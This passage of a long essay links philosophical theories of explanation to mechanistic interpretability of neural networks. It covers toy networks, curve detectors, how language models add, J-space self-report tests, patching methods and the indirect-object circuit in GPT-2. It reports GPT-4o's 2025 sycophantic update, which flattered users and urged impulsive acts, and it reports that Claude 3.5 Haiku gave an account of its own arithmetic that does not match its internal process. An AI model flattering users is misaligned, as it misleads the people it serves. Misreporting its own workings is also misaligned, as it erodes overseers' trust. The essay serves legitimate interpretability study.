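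What-if questions can also expose a wrong summary. Someone might describe this network as keeping the smaller number it has read so far. Suppose it reads 3, then 1, then a third number, 4. The second step leaves (0, 2) in the units, W_hh turns this into (2, −2), and adding (4, −4) gives (6, −6). The first output is 6, which is 4 − 1 + 3. The network subtracts what it has from what it reads next, without ever storing the smaller number, and with two numbers this happens to be enough.

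Woodward's account does not clearly disqualify the record. No what-if question can be answered from the table alone, but someone with the weights and equations can answer all of them by running the network again each time. That includes questions that cannot be answered with the formula x1 − x0, such as what would happen if a single weight changed. Critics have objected that on Woodward's view the most detailed explanation must therefore always be the best. Woodward has since argued that coarse facts can make finer ones irrelevant. The network is a clear example, because once the difference between the two units is fixed, the output is the same whether they hold (3, 0), (4, 1) or (103, 100).

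### One pattern or a mechanism

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued instead that an explanation fits many facts into a few patterns of reasoning. For Kitcher, science advances understanding when it derives a wide range of conclusions by using the same patterns repeatedly, and it is better to have fewer patterns with a stricter form. He also used this account to answer the flagpole problem. People already explain the sizes of things by how they came into being and what happened to them afterwards. A second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would add nothing, and it could not replace the first because many objects cast no shadow.

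Kitcher's account doesn't clearly rank the algebra above the rule "multiply by the weights, add, and set negatives to zero", or the rule above the algebra. The algebra replaces endlessly many separate runs with one short derivation. But the rule is a pattern too, and it covers every pair of numbers and, with other weights, every other network of this kind. It is therefore wider in range than the algebra, though looser in form, and Kitcher gave no general rule for weighing range against strictness.

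It also has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. Newton's laws let an astronomer deduce the present state of the planets from their future state as easily as the reverse, and with the same pattern, yet people think the present explains the future. In the network, x0 always equals x1 minus the first output. That formula is as short and general as the correct one, but it derives the cause from the effect.

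Laws are scarce in the life sciences, so philosophers of biology needed an account of explanation that could do without them. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver supplied a very influential one in 2000, in which a mechanism must regularly take a system from a starting condition to a final one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes between using mechanisms to explain how something came about, such as how children come to be able to remember events, and using them to explain how it works now, such as how people store a memory. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. A clock won't keep time if its parts are rearranged, whereas a sandpile weighs the same however its grains are arranged.

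For ARC's network the historical question has a dull answer, which is that researchers picked the weights. The other question has a better one:

- On reading the first number, the network stores it as a difference between two units.
- On reading the second, it subtracts the stored number from it.
- The output weights then turn the sign of the result into a choice of position.

The order of the two numbers is part of the mechanism, since reversing it reverses the outputs. But the units have no fixed roles. After the first number, the first unit holds x0 if x0 is positive. After the second, it holds the amount by which x1 exceeds x0.

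A common problem with mechanistic explanations is deciding how much detail to include. Hodgkin and Huxley's classic model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell's membrane but did not describe how the molecules do this, so Craver called it a sketch of a mechanism. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* traces the resulting dispute. Craver and David Kaplan proposed that a model explains more when it describes more of the structures and causes responsible for a phenomenon. Mazviita Chirimuuta took this to mean "the more detail the better", and objected that some models in neuroscience explain because they leave the details out. Kaplan and Craver replied that they had meant only relevant details. That reply is reasonable, but they still need a test of relevance.

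### A square peg

Hilary Putnam's best-known example on this subject is a rigid square peg and a board with two holes, one square and one round. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. Suppose the peg is 15 millimetres on each side and both holes are 16 millimetres across. The peg's diagonal is 15 × √2, or about 21.2 millimetres, which is too wide for the round hole. In principle, a physicist could list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and deduce from the laws of physics that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this was a bad explanation, if it was one at all. The peg doesn't fit because it is rigid and too wide, and this would be equally true of a wooden peg and a steel one, even though their particles differ.

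The list of particles meets the condition in the third premise just as the network's record does. If Putnam is right about the peg, that premise is false, and the argument that the record is an explanation fails.

Michael Strevens turned this thought into a procedure. It starts with a deduction that runs from all the causes of an event to the event itself. It then removes every premise the conclusion doesn't need, and weakens the others as long as the conclusion still follows. When a rock breaks a window, the rock's exact path affects the shape of the pieces but not whether the window breaks, so the procedure removes the path from an explanation of why the window broke.

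The procedure removes a lot of detail from the explanation of why the network chose the second position for (3, 1). It replaces the exact inputs with the weaker premise that the first number is positive and larger than the second, and it drops the four weights that were multiplied by zero. Those weights do matter for some other pairs, but even then the four output weights only need to have the right signs. One unit is always at zero when the network reads out its answer, so the output weights could be 0.2, −7, −50 and 3 without changing a single choice. The explanation that remains is roughly the three-step mechanism above.

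Strevens needs a limit on how far a premise can be weakened. A sonic boom can also break a window, and "either a rock hit it or there was a sonic boom" is a weaker premise than "a rock hit it", but it doesn't improve the explanation. He therefore requires that the causes a premise covers be physically similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics find this requirement vague. Biologists also use the same equations for lions and zebras as for spiders and flies, though the two pairs are not physically similar in any obvious sense. What counts as similar is even less clear for neural networks, because two networks with very different weights may compute the same thing.

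### The reductionist's reply

A reductionist can accept all of this and still deny that anything is missing from the record, because every line of the algebra follows from the weights and equations. Elliott Sober made the general case in 1999, arguing that adding lower-level details to an explanation does no harm, since the worst anyone can say of the result is that it "explains too much", and that the lower level produces what happens at higher ones. He thought that physics can in principle give complete causes for every event, but that "illumination is to some degree in the eye of the beholder". A reductionist can therefore attribute the preference for a shorter explanation to the people who hold it, not to a gap in the record.

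Some philosophers would go further and say that no record is needed, because the mechanism itself is the explanation. On this view, which Hochstein describes, the cut brake line and the drunk driver explain a car crash, and anyone's account of them is merely a description. A network would likewise be the explanation of its own outputs. William Bechtel objected that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". Unlike a brake line, an explanation answers a question and can be right or wrong.

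Sober's reply is correct about information, since the algebra contains no fact about the network that the weights and equations do not imply. But his claim that extra detail does no harm is less convincing, as his own example of smoking and lung cancer shows. He held that the separate carcinogens in smoke give a deeper explanation than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any one of those carcinogens accounts for only some of the cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. An accurate list of carcinogens may therefore fail to identify what the cases have in common.

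Likewise, it is a fact about the network that the output depends only on the difference between the two units, whether or not anybody finds this illuminating, and a researcher can test it with an intervention. A being that saw every consequence of the weights at a glance would know this fact without doing any algebra, but the fact would still be different from the list of activations. So the record, together with the weights and equations, is a complete basis for an explanation, and the explanation is the part of what follows from them that identifies what the output depends on. How much it matters that people are slow to find that part is a separate question.

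### Choosing the parts

If the complete record contains too much, we need a rule for what to keep. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that philosophers of mechanism don't have one. Her test case is a nerve cell that, when exposed to neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells), releases neurotransmitters itself. In the textbook account, channels open in the membrane, ions rush in, and further channels open in a wave along the cell. Franklin-Hall compares this account with three bad ones.

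The first describes a slight vibration of the membrane, which the chemicals produce and which reliably comes before the release but does not cause it. The second divides the cell into four equal lengths, each of which changes the state of the next. The third describes every atom. All three are accurate and have organised parts that lead from the input to the output, so they satisfy the basic definition of a mechanism. Franklin-Hall calls their faults errors of causation, carving and zooming, respectively.

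She then tries out the rules that mechanists have offered. Craver wants real parts to be detectable in several independent ways, open to manipulation, present under normal conditions, and stable in their properties. Quarters of a cell pass all four tests, at least in the versions mechanists could accept. They also pass Craver's more elaborate test, that changing the part should change the whole and vice versa. A philosopher who defines good parts as whatever competent scientists treat as parts is only reporting what scientists do.

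Zooming leads to what Franklin-Hall calls the stop problem. Mechanists think that describing the parts of a black box improves an explanation, but they tend to think that describing the parts of those parts does not improve it further. They need to explain why going down a second level doesn't help if going down the first did.

Of the three errors, causation is the easiest to deal with in a network. Mechanists can borrow Woodward's account, as Franklin-Hall allows, and a researcher can easily carry out the interventions, as with the sum and the difference. Carving is difficult even with ten parameters. One correct description of ARC's network has two units and a rule that sets negatives to zero. Another has a single quantity, the difference d between the units, which starts at zero and follows the rule "new d = number read − old d". The second description is shorter and predicts every output,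 but it omits σ, so nobody could use it to work out what happens when σ is removed. The definition of a mechanism gives no reason to prefer either description.

Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanists' account is unfinished, not that it is wrong. Her objection is probably more serious for networks than for cells, because biologists can start from the parts described in textbooks, whereas the obvious parts of a trained network, its single units, often have no clear function.

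### Curves in an image network

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, nevertheless think that researchers should look for mechanisms. They contrast this with the more common practice of applying separate tools to separate cases, such as ranking the features of an image by their influence on one classification. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would show that it affected the classification, but not why. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

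Kästner and Crook want researchers to study large networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into smaller functions, finding the components that carry them out, and putting the pieces back together. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team first generated images that strongly activate particular units, and used these to sort the units of the first five layers into families. One family seemed to detect curves. The researchers traced its connections back to the input and found that units sensitive to simple striped patterns feed into line detectors, which in turn feed into curve detectors. They checked the units' responses to natural photographs, and used artificial images to test whether the units were detecting particular curved objects rather than curves in general. The units responded to curves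 of any colour, filled or unfilled.

A member of Olah's team then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the structure the team had found. This detector responded to the same images in a very similar way to the original. The original circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the team said that a few English sentences were enough to describe its algorithm. Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilding as a severe test, one that the team's account would probably have failed if it had been false.

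This is good evidence that a record can be turned into an explanation for more than toy networks. However, it covers only one family of units in the early layers, and Kästner and Crook hope for an account of how whole systems work. They also don't give a general rule for choosing parts. They count something as a relevant element of a system if it is a robust pattern that underlies the system's behaviour and bears on what a particular person wants to know, so the choice depends partly on the person.

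Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that it is a defect if a network can be divided into parts in more than one way. A sparse autoencoder, for example, will find either one broad feature or several narrower ones in the same activations, depending on its settings. Such results worry researchers, who often write as if a network had one true set of parts. But biologists treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step when they study a brain circuit and as a whole mechanism when they study ion channels, and neither level is the real one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Causal abstraction, a formal method for relating simple descriptions of a network to detailed ones, fits this approach.

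This partly answers Franklin-Hall. Dividing a nerve cell into quarters is little help to someone who wants to know which drug will block the signal, because the drug acts on channels. The same answer helps less with zooming, since a description of every atom would support more interventions than any other description. The best available answer to that problem is Strevens's, which is to leave out whatever makes no difference to the outcome in question.

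Both answers require someone to specify the outcome being explained. Williams and colleagues observe that the search for a mechanism normally begins with a careful description of the behaviour to be explained. In ARC's network, the sizes of the four output weights belong in the explanation if the behaviour is the exact outputs, −2 and 2, but are irrelevant if it is only which position the network marks.

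## What exactly is to be explained when a model does something?

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. ARC's network had two obvious ones, the exact outputs and the choice of position. A language model has many more, and people who ask "why did the model do that?" often don't say which one they mean.

Addition is a convenient example. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three language models with six to eight billion parameters all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One of the models, GPT-J, got 80.5 per cent of them right. We could ask about:

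- a single output, such as the answer it gave to 36 + 59
- a regular pattern, such as its trouble with larger numbers
- a capability, namely that it can add at all
- a failure, such as any of the 1,950 or so sums it got wrong

An explanation of one of these may not explain another. A model could have memorised 36 + 59 and still calculate most other sums, so an account of how it adds might be wrong about this one. A capability also covers problems that nobody has tried yet, so a claim about it needs an input distribution (the range of inputs the claim covers and how often each occurs) and a tolerance (the amount of error it allows). Capabilities can also be hidden. Kantamneni and Tegmark first gave the models bare sums, and got much better results from the same weights when they added instructions.

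An answer counts as a failure only by some standard, since the network multiplies and adds in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. A failure may also need a different explanation from a success. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account by replacing activations inside GPT-J, using only sums the model could do, so those tests are weak evidence about the sums it couldn't.

### Clover rather than lavender

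In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that someone who asks why something happened is asking why it happened instead of certain alternatives, which the speaker often leaves unstated. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, why he ate the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. These questions have different answers even though they are about the same event.

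Peter Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, an answer must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. The usual example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and most of them never do. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, this explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, but not why Jones has it when most other people with syphilis don't.

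We can ask several questions of this kind about the bee poem that Claude wrote for Gyges. Gyges's request explains why Claude wrote a poem rather than an essay, and why it used trochaic hexameter rather than iambic pentameter. But the request cannot explain why Claude got the meter right rather than making a clumsy attempt at it, because Gyges would have made the same request either way. We need to know something about the training or the weights to explain that.

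The clover in the poem is more difficult. If the question is why the poem mentions clover rather than carburettors, the training data probably answers it, since people often mention clover when they write about bees. But they also mention lavender, and to explain why the poem has clover instead, we might need to know about the preceding words, some detail of the weights, or the random number used to pick the token. If another random number would have produced lavender from the same weights and text, then the random number made the difference. Claude gave its own reasons for the clover. Gyges thinks they are probably at least partly true, but doesn't know what in the network produced them either.

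Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) answered a question of this kind about a different poem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features promoted others that are active before comparisons, which helps explain the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit" instead.

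In 25 other poems, the researchers activated a feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool missed some features.

### Where GPT-4o's flattery came from

People who agree on the alternatives may still want different kinds of answer. Van Fraassen pointed out that blood circulates because the heart pumps it, and also because it brings oxygen to the tissues. For a trained network, the main choice is between explaining how a behaviour came about and explaining how it works now. The first kind of explanation cites the data, the rewards and the history of training.

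In 2025, OpenAI explained a model's behaviour by its origin. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, it attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May.

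OpenAI makes such an update by first training the model on examples of ideal answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training procedure changes the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

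Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still cause a problem together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old rewards favour a frank answer over a flattering one by 4 points, and that each of three changes moves the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. The frank answer is still 2.5 points ahead after any one change and 1 point ahead after any two, but with all three the flattering answer is ahead by half a point. Leaving out any one change would then have prevented the problem, so it would be misleading to call just one of them the cause.

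The best evidence for OpenAI's account is that the flattery came with the update and the earlier version was more balanced, so the difference must come from something OpenAI changed. But the withdrawal reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. For the thumbs signal, OpenAI relied on the general point that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. For memory, it had seen cases where the feature made flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model with one change left out. It called the account an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part", which is about as much as this evidence supports.

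OpenAI also explained why it failed to stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The company went with the users' reactions. These facts explain why OpenAI released the model, but not why the model flattered users.

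The account does not describe what happened inside the network. The new weights might have made approving phrases more likely in general, or the network might have estimated what each user wanted to hear and written that. These two possibilities predict different responses to a user who asks for harsh criticism. Nor do we know whether one mechanism produced both the flattery and the encouragement to act on impulse. Before the withdrawal, OpenAI found that it could reduce much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The behaviour therefore depended on both those instructions and the new weights, but this doesn't show how the two combined.

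OpenAI still fixed the problem, because it only needed to know which version to restore. To predict where else the same weights might cause trouble, it would need to know more about how the model works.

### How language models add

Addition is the reverse case. Nobody can identify the training examples that taught a model to add, but researchers have a fairly detailed account of how some models do it.

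Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the activations that GPT-J produces when it reads a number. They found that a few repeating patterns and a straight line describe these activations well. For a number a, the description is:

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the list of activations and C is a table of numbers that the researchers fitted to them. Each value of T, called a period, places the number a on a circle that takes T steps to go round. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 36 are at the same point. The circles and the straight line together form a kind of helix, and nine numbers are enough to specify a position on it.

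On this account, the model adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then through the other. These are the angles for 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less any full turns | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

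The circle with period 100 gives each sum below 100 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use the circles because they make addition more accurate than a straight line alone would.

To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activations for that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the original activations. A general-purpose summary of the activations, also made of nine numbers, raised it by up to 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

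They also found roughly where in GPT-J each step happens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position in the text. The ordinary units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About one per cent of these units were enough for the model to complete 80 per cent of the sums.

The account has a gap at the step that does the adding. There is a standard formula that would do the job:

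cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With the angles for 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model does something like this, but they couldn't find the calculation in the network. They know what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not how those layers compute the output from the input.

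The finding also covers only part of how language models do arithmetic. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, on multiplying by 1.5 and on a simple equation. Some models read numbers one digit at a time, and they must need extra steps to combine the digits. But the mechanism may be used for more than sums. Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work internally, reports that one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, works out the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

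Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in a different way. They built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, and traced which features affected which others when the model read one particular prompt. They were satisfied with the result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and 36 + 59 was one of those. Two sets of features work on it in parallel:

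- An approximate path responds to one number near 36 and another near 60, and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- A last-digit path responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 nearest 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. So the 9 in the answer comes from the approximate path and the 5 from the last-digit path. At school, children add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The network doesn't seem to need a carried 1, because its approximate path adds the whole numbers and not just their tens.

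The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't obviously about addition. The model used it to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The explanation of a single output therefore also covers part of a wider pattern, although the researchers don't know how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition.

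### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It gave the school calculation, including the carried 1.

The model's explanation proves that the answer is 95, but it is mostly a poor description of what the network did. One part is nearly right, since the network does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5, but the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying. They say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody described to it.

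Another network that really did carry the 1, and had learned to explain itself from the same texts, would probably give the same reply. The reply would be true, but only by luck, because it would not depend on how the network had added. A model's own account is good evidence of how it worked only if the account would have been different had the model worked differently. Researchers can test this by changing something inside the model and seeing whether its account changes too.

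Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. They first looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer they calculated:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer)

J is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, that a small change in a layer's activations has on the final activations at the same position or a later one. Combining J with the network's last step, which turns activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, gives one pattern per token. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the activations that a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25, can produce together.

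In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby pattern before it answered, it said "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because they had chosen the patterns for their effect on words. In a harder test, they took the model's activations when someone asked it about a concept and split them into the part inside the J-space, typically only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same strength and tried the swap with each. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the rest.

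They also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and then activated the pattern for a concept such as lightning. The model named the right concept in most trials. But they had written the start of its reply for it, including the claim that it had detected a thought. The test shows that the model can name an implanted concept, but not that it would notice one unprompted.

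Other tests suggest that a model can report information correctly without using the representation behind that report to do the task itself. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named the language as Spanish. After this representation was swapped from Spanish to French, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

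The researchers found something similar when the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke the lines in about the right places with no numbers in its J-space. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. The answer of 46 was correct and depended on the model's internal state, but it did not explain how the model decided where to break a line.

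Addition may be similar. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers. The model might be able to report these intermediate results. But we can't tell from the 21 whether the network added by carrying a digit, rotating a helix or combining an approximate path with an exact one. The tests of verbal report likewise concern which concept is active, not how the network arrived at it.

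The method also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and it reveals little of use in the first third of a model's layers. Swapping number words often failed, either because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because its patterns for them don't match the ones found with the lens. Swapping intermediate facts, such as replacing a spider with an ant in a question about legs, changed the answer as expected in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

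Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*), two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, discussed it with one of the researchers during the study, which changed partly in response to their questions. Their criticism is useful, but it is not a replication. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats a small example on an open model.

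A model's account of its working is more believable when it writes the account before answering, because the written steps can then affect the answer. Haiku described carrying the 1 only after it had answered 95, so that description could not have helped produce the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest patterns in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. They think the model was using the written steps to hold results it would otherwise have kept in the J-space. The written steps may still leave out other things that affected the answer.

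## What shows that a proposed mechanism is the one the network uses?

Because a model's own account of its working is unreliable, researchers have to test a proposed mechanism on the network itself. The tests differ greatly in how much they can show. Zhimin Hu and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several claims that are easy to confuse. From the easiest to establish to the hardest, they are:

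1. The activations contain a certain piece of information.
2. The network's behaviour depends on the part that contains it.
3. That part does a particular job.
4. The jobs of different parts fit together as the explanation claims.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false. Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. A researcher who studies single units may find tidy results even if the network produces the behaviour through patterns spread over many units.

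### Information that the network doesn't use

To find out what information activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some property from them. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In ARC's ten-parameter network, for example, a probe could easily learn to predict the sum of the two units, although the next step uses only their difference.

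Larger networks behave similarly. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require, and a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered. Similarly, neuroscientists can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will classify it.

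Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must correlate with the property, and removing the information about it must make the model do worse at its task. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by inserting activations from a different input. The swap that made Claude say "Rugby" instead of "Soccer" tests this third condition.

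### Removing and replacing parts

Ablation tests whether behaviour depends on a part of the network. A researcher runs the network twice on the same input, the second time replacing the part's activation with another value. The later layers compute as usual from the new value, and the researcher compares the two outputs.

The simplest replacement for a unit's activation is zero, but this can disrupt the network more than intended. Suppose the activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it. Setting the activation to zero removes the variation that carried information, but it also leaves the next layer with −10 instead of a value between −1 and 1. Replacing the activation with its average, 10, removes only the variation.

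Activation patching uses a value from another run instead:

1. Run the network on one sentence and record the output.
2. Run it on a similar sentence that has a different answer, and save the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, with one part's activation replaced by the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the second sentence's answer.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) counts patching as a kind of ablation, because patching deletes whatever differs between the two sentences and keeps what they share.

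A large effect shows that the part matters but is little evidence of what it does, as with Jonas and Kording's 186 apparently game-specific transistors. The size of the effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose song is disrupted at once if experimenters briefly silence one brain region, but recovers if they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that receive signals from the region, which makes the region look more important than it is.

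In language models, however, ablation often understates how much a part contributes. When a researcher removes an attention head, later parts may partly make up for it within the same run, which is called self-repair. If a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right word, and a later head adds 2.5 extra points when the first is missing, ablation will show an effect of only half a point. The amount of self-repair varies from one input to the next, so a researcher can't simply correct for it.

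### What the Golden Gate experiment showed

Steering means changing a model's output by adding to or fixing its activations. In Anthropic's 2024 Golden Gate Bridge experiment, for example, researchers held one feature at a high value. The experiment is good evidence that turning this feature up is enough to put the bridge into Claude's answers. The researchers already knew that the feature was active when Claude discussed the bridge, so they had evidence for the first two claims on the list.

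Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature did not show what the feature normally does. It might carry the information that the text is about the bridge, which later layers use to retrieve facts about it. Or it might just make words like "Golden Gate" more likely. In either case, a model with the feature turned up would talk about the bridge.

A different experiment could distinguish these two possibilities. Suppose we turn the feature off and ask the model which city lies at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. If later layers use the feature to recall facts, the model should have more trouble answering "San Francisco". If the feature only promotes the bridge's name, the answer should hardly change. Self-repair could blur the result, so we would also want to check what the later layers do. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which researchers state what operation the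 part performs and work out which later activations should change and which should not.

Finding out how parts work together takes several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to plan a movement and then wait. A region on each side of the brain was active during the wait. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Apparently either side could keep the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

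### A drink for Mary

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to collect all these kinds of evidence for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers made many such sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects.

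They measured success by the difference between two logits, the scores that a language model gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but an average probability of only 49 per cent, since many other words could come next.

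The researchers noticed that a simple algorithm would do the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out. An attention head works at one position in the text and reads from earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
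| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", get the same information by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
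| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", read from "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the final "to", lower the score of the name they read from |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do the name movers' job when those are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything after a head, so it doesn't separate the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. In path patching, the researcher replaces one head's activation, freezes all the other heads at their original values, and records what reaches the chosen destination. The researcher then runs the original sentence again, replacing only that destination's value with the recorded one. Wang and colleagues took the replacement activations from sentences with three different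 names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so the algorithm had no repeated name to discard.

Three heads had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. On average, 59 per cent of their attention went to that name. The researchers then calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is evidence that the three heads copy names, which their direct effect alone does not show.

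The evidence about the S-inhibition heads is better still. These heads might pass on information to the name movers about which name to avoid, or about which position to avoid. The researchers tested these possibilities separately by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the outputs carried the right name but the wrong position, the average difference between the logits fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit on average. When they carried the right position but the wrong name, the difference fell only to 1.77. With both wrong, it was −3.16. The heads therefore pass on both kinds of information, but position matters more.

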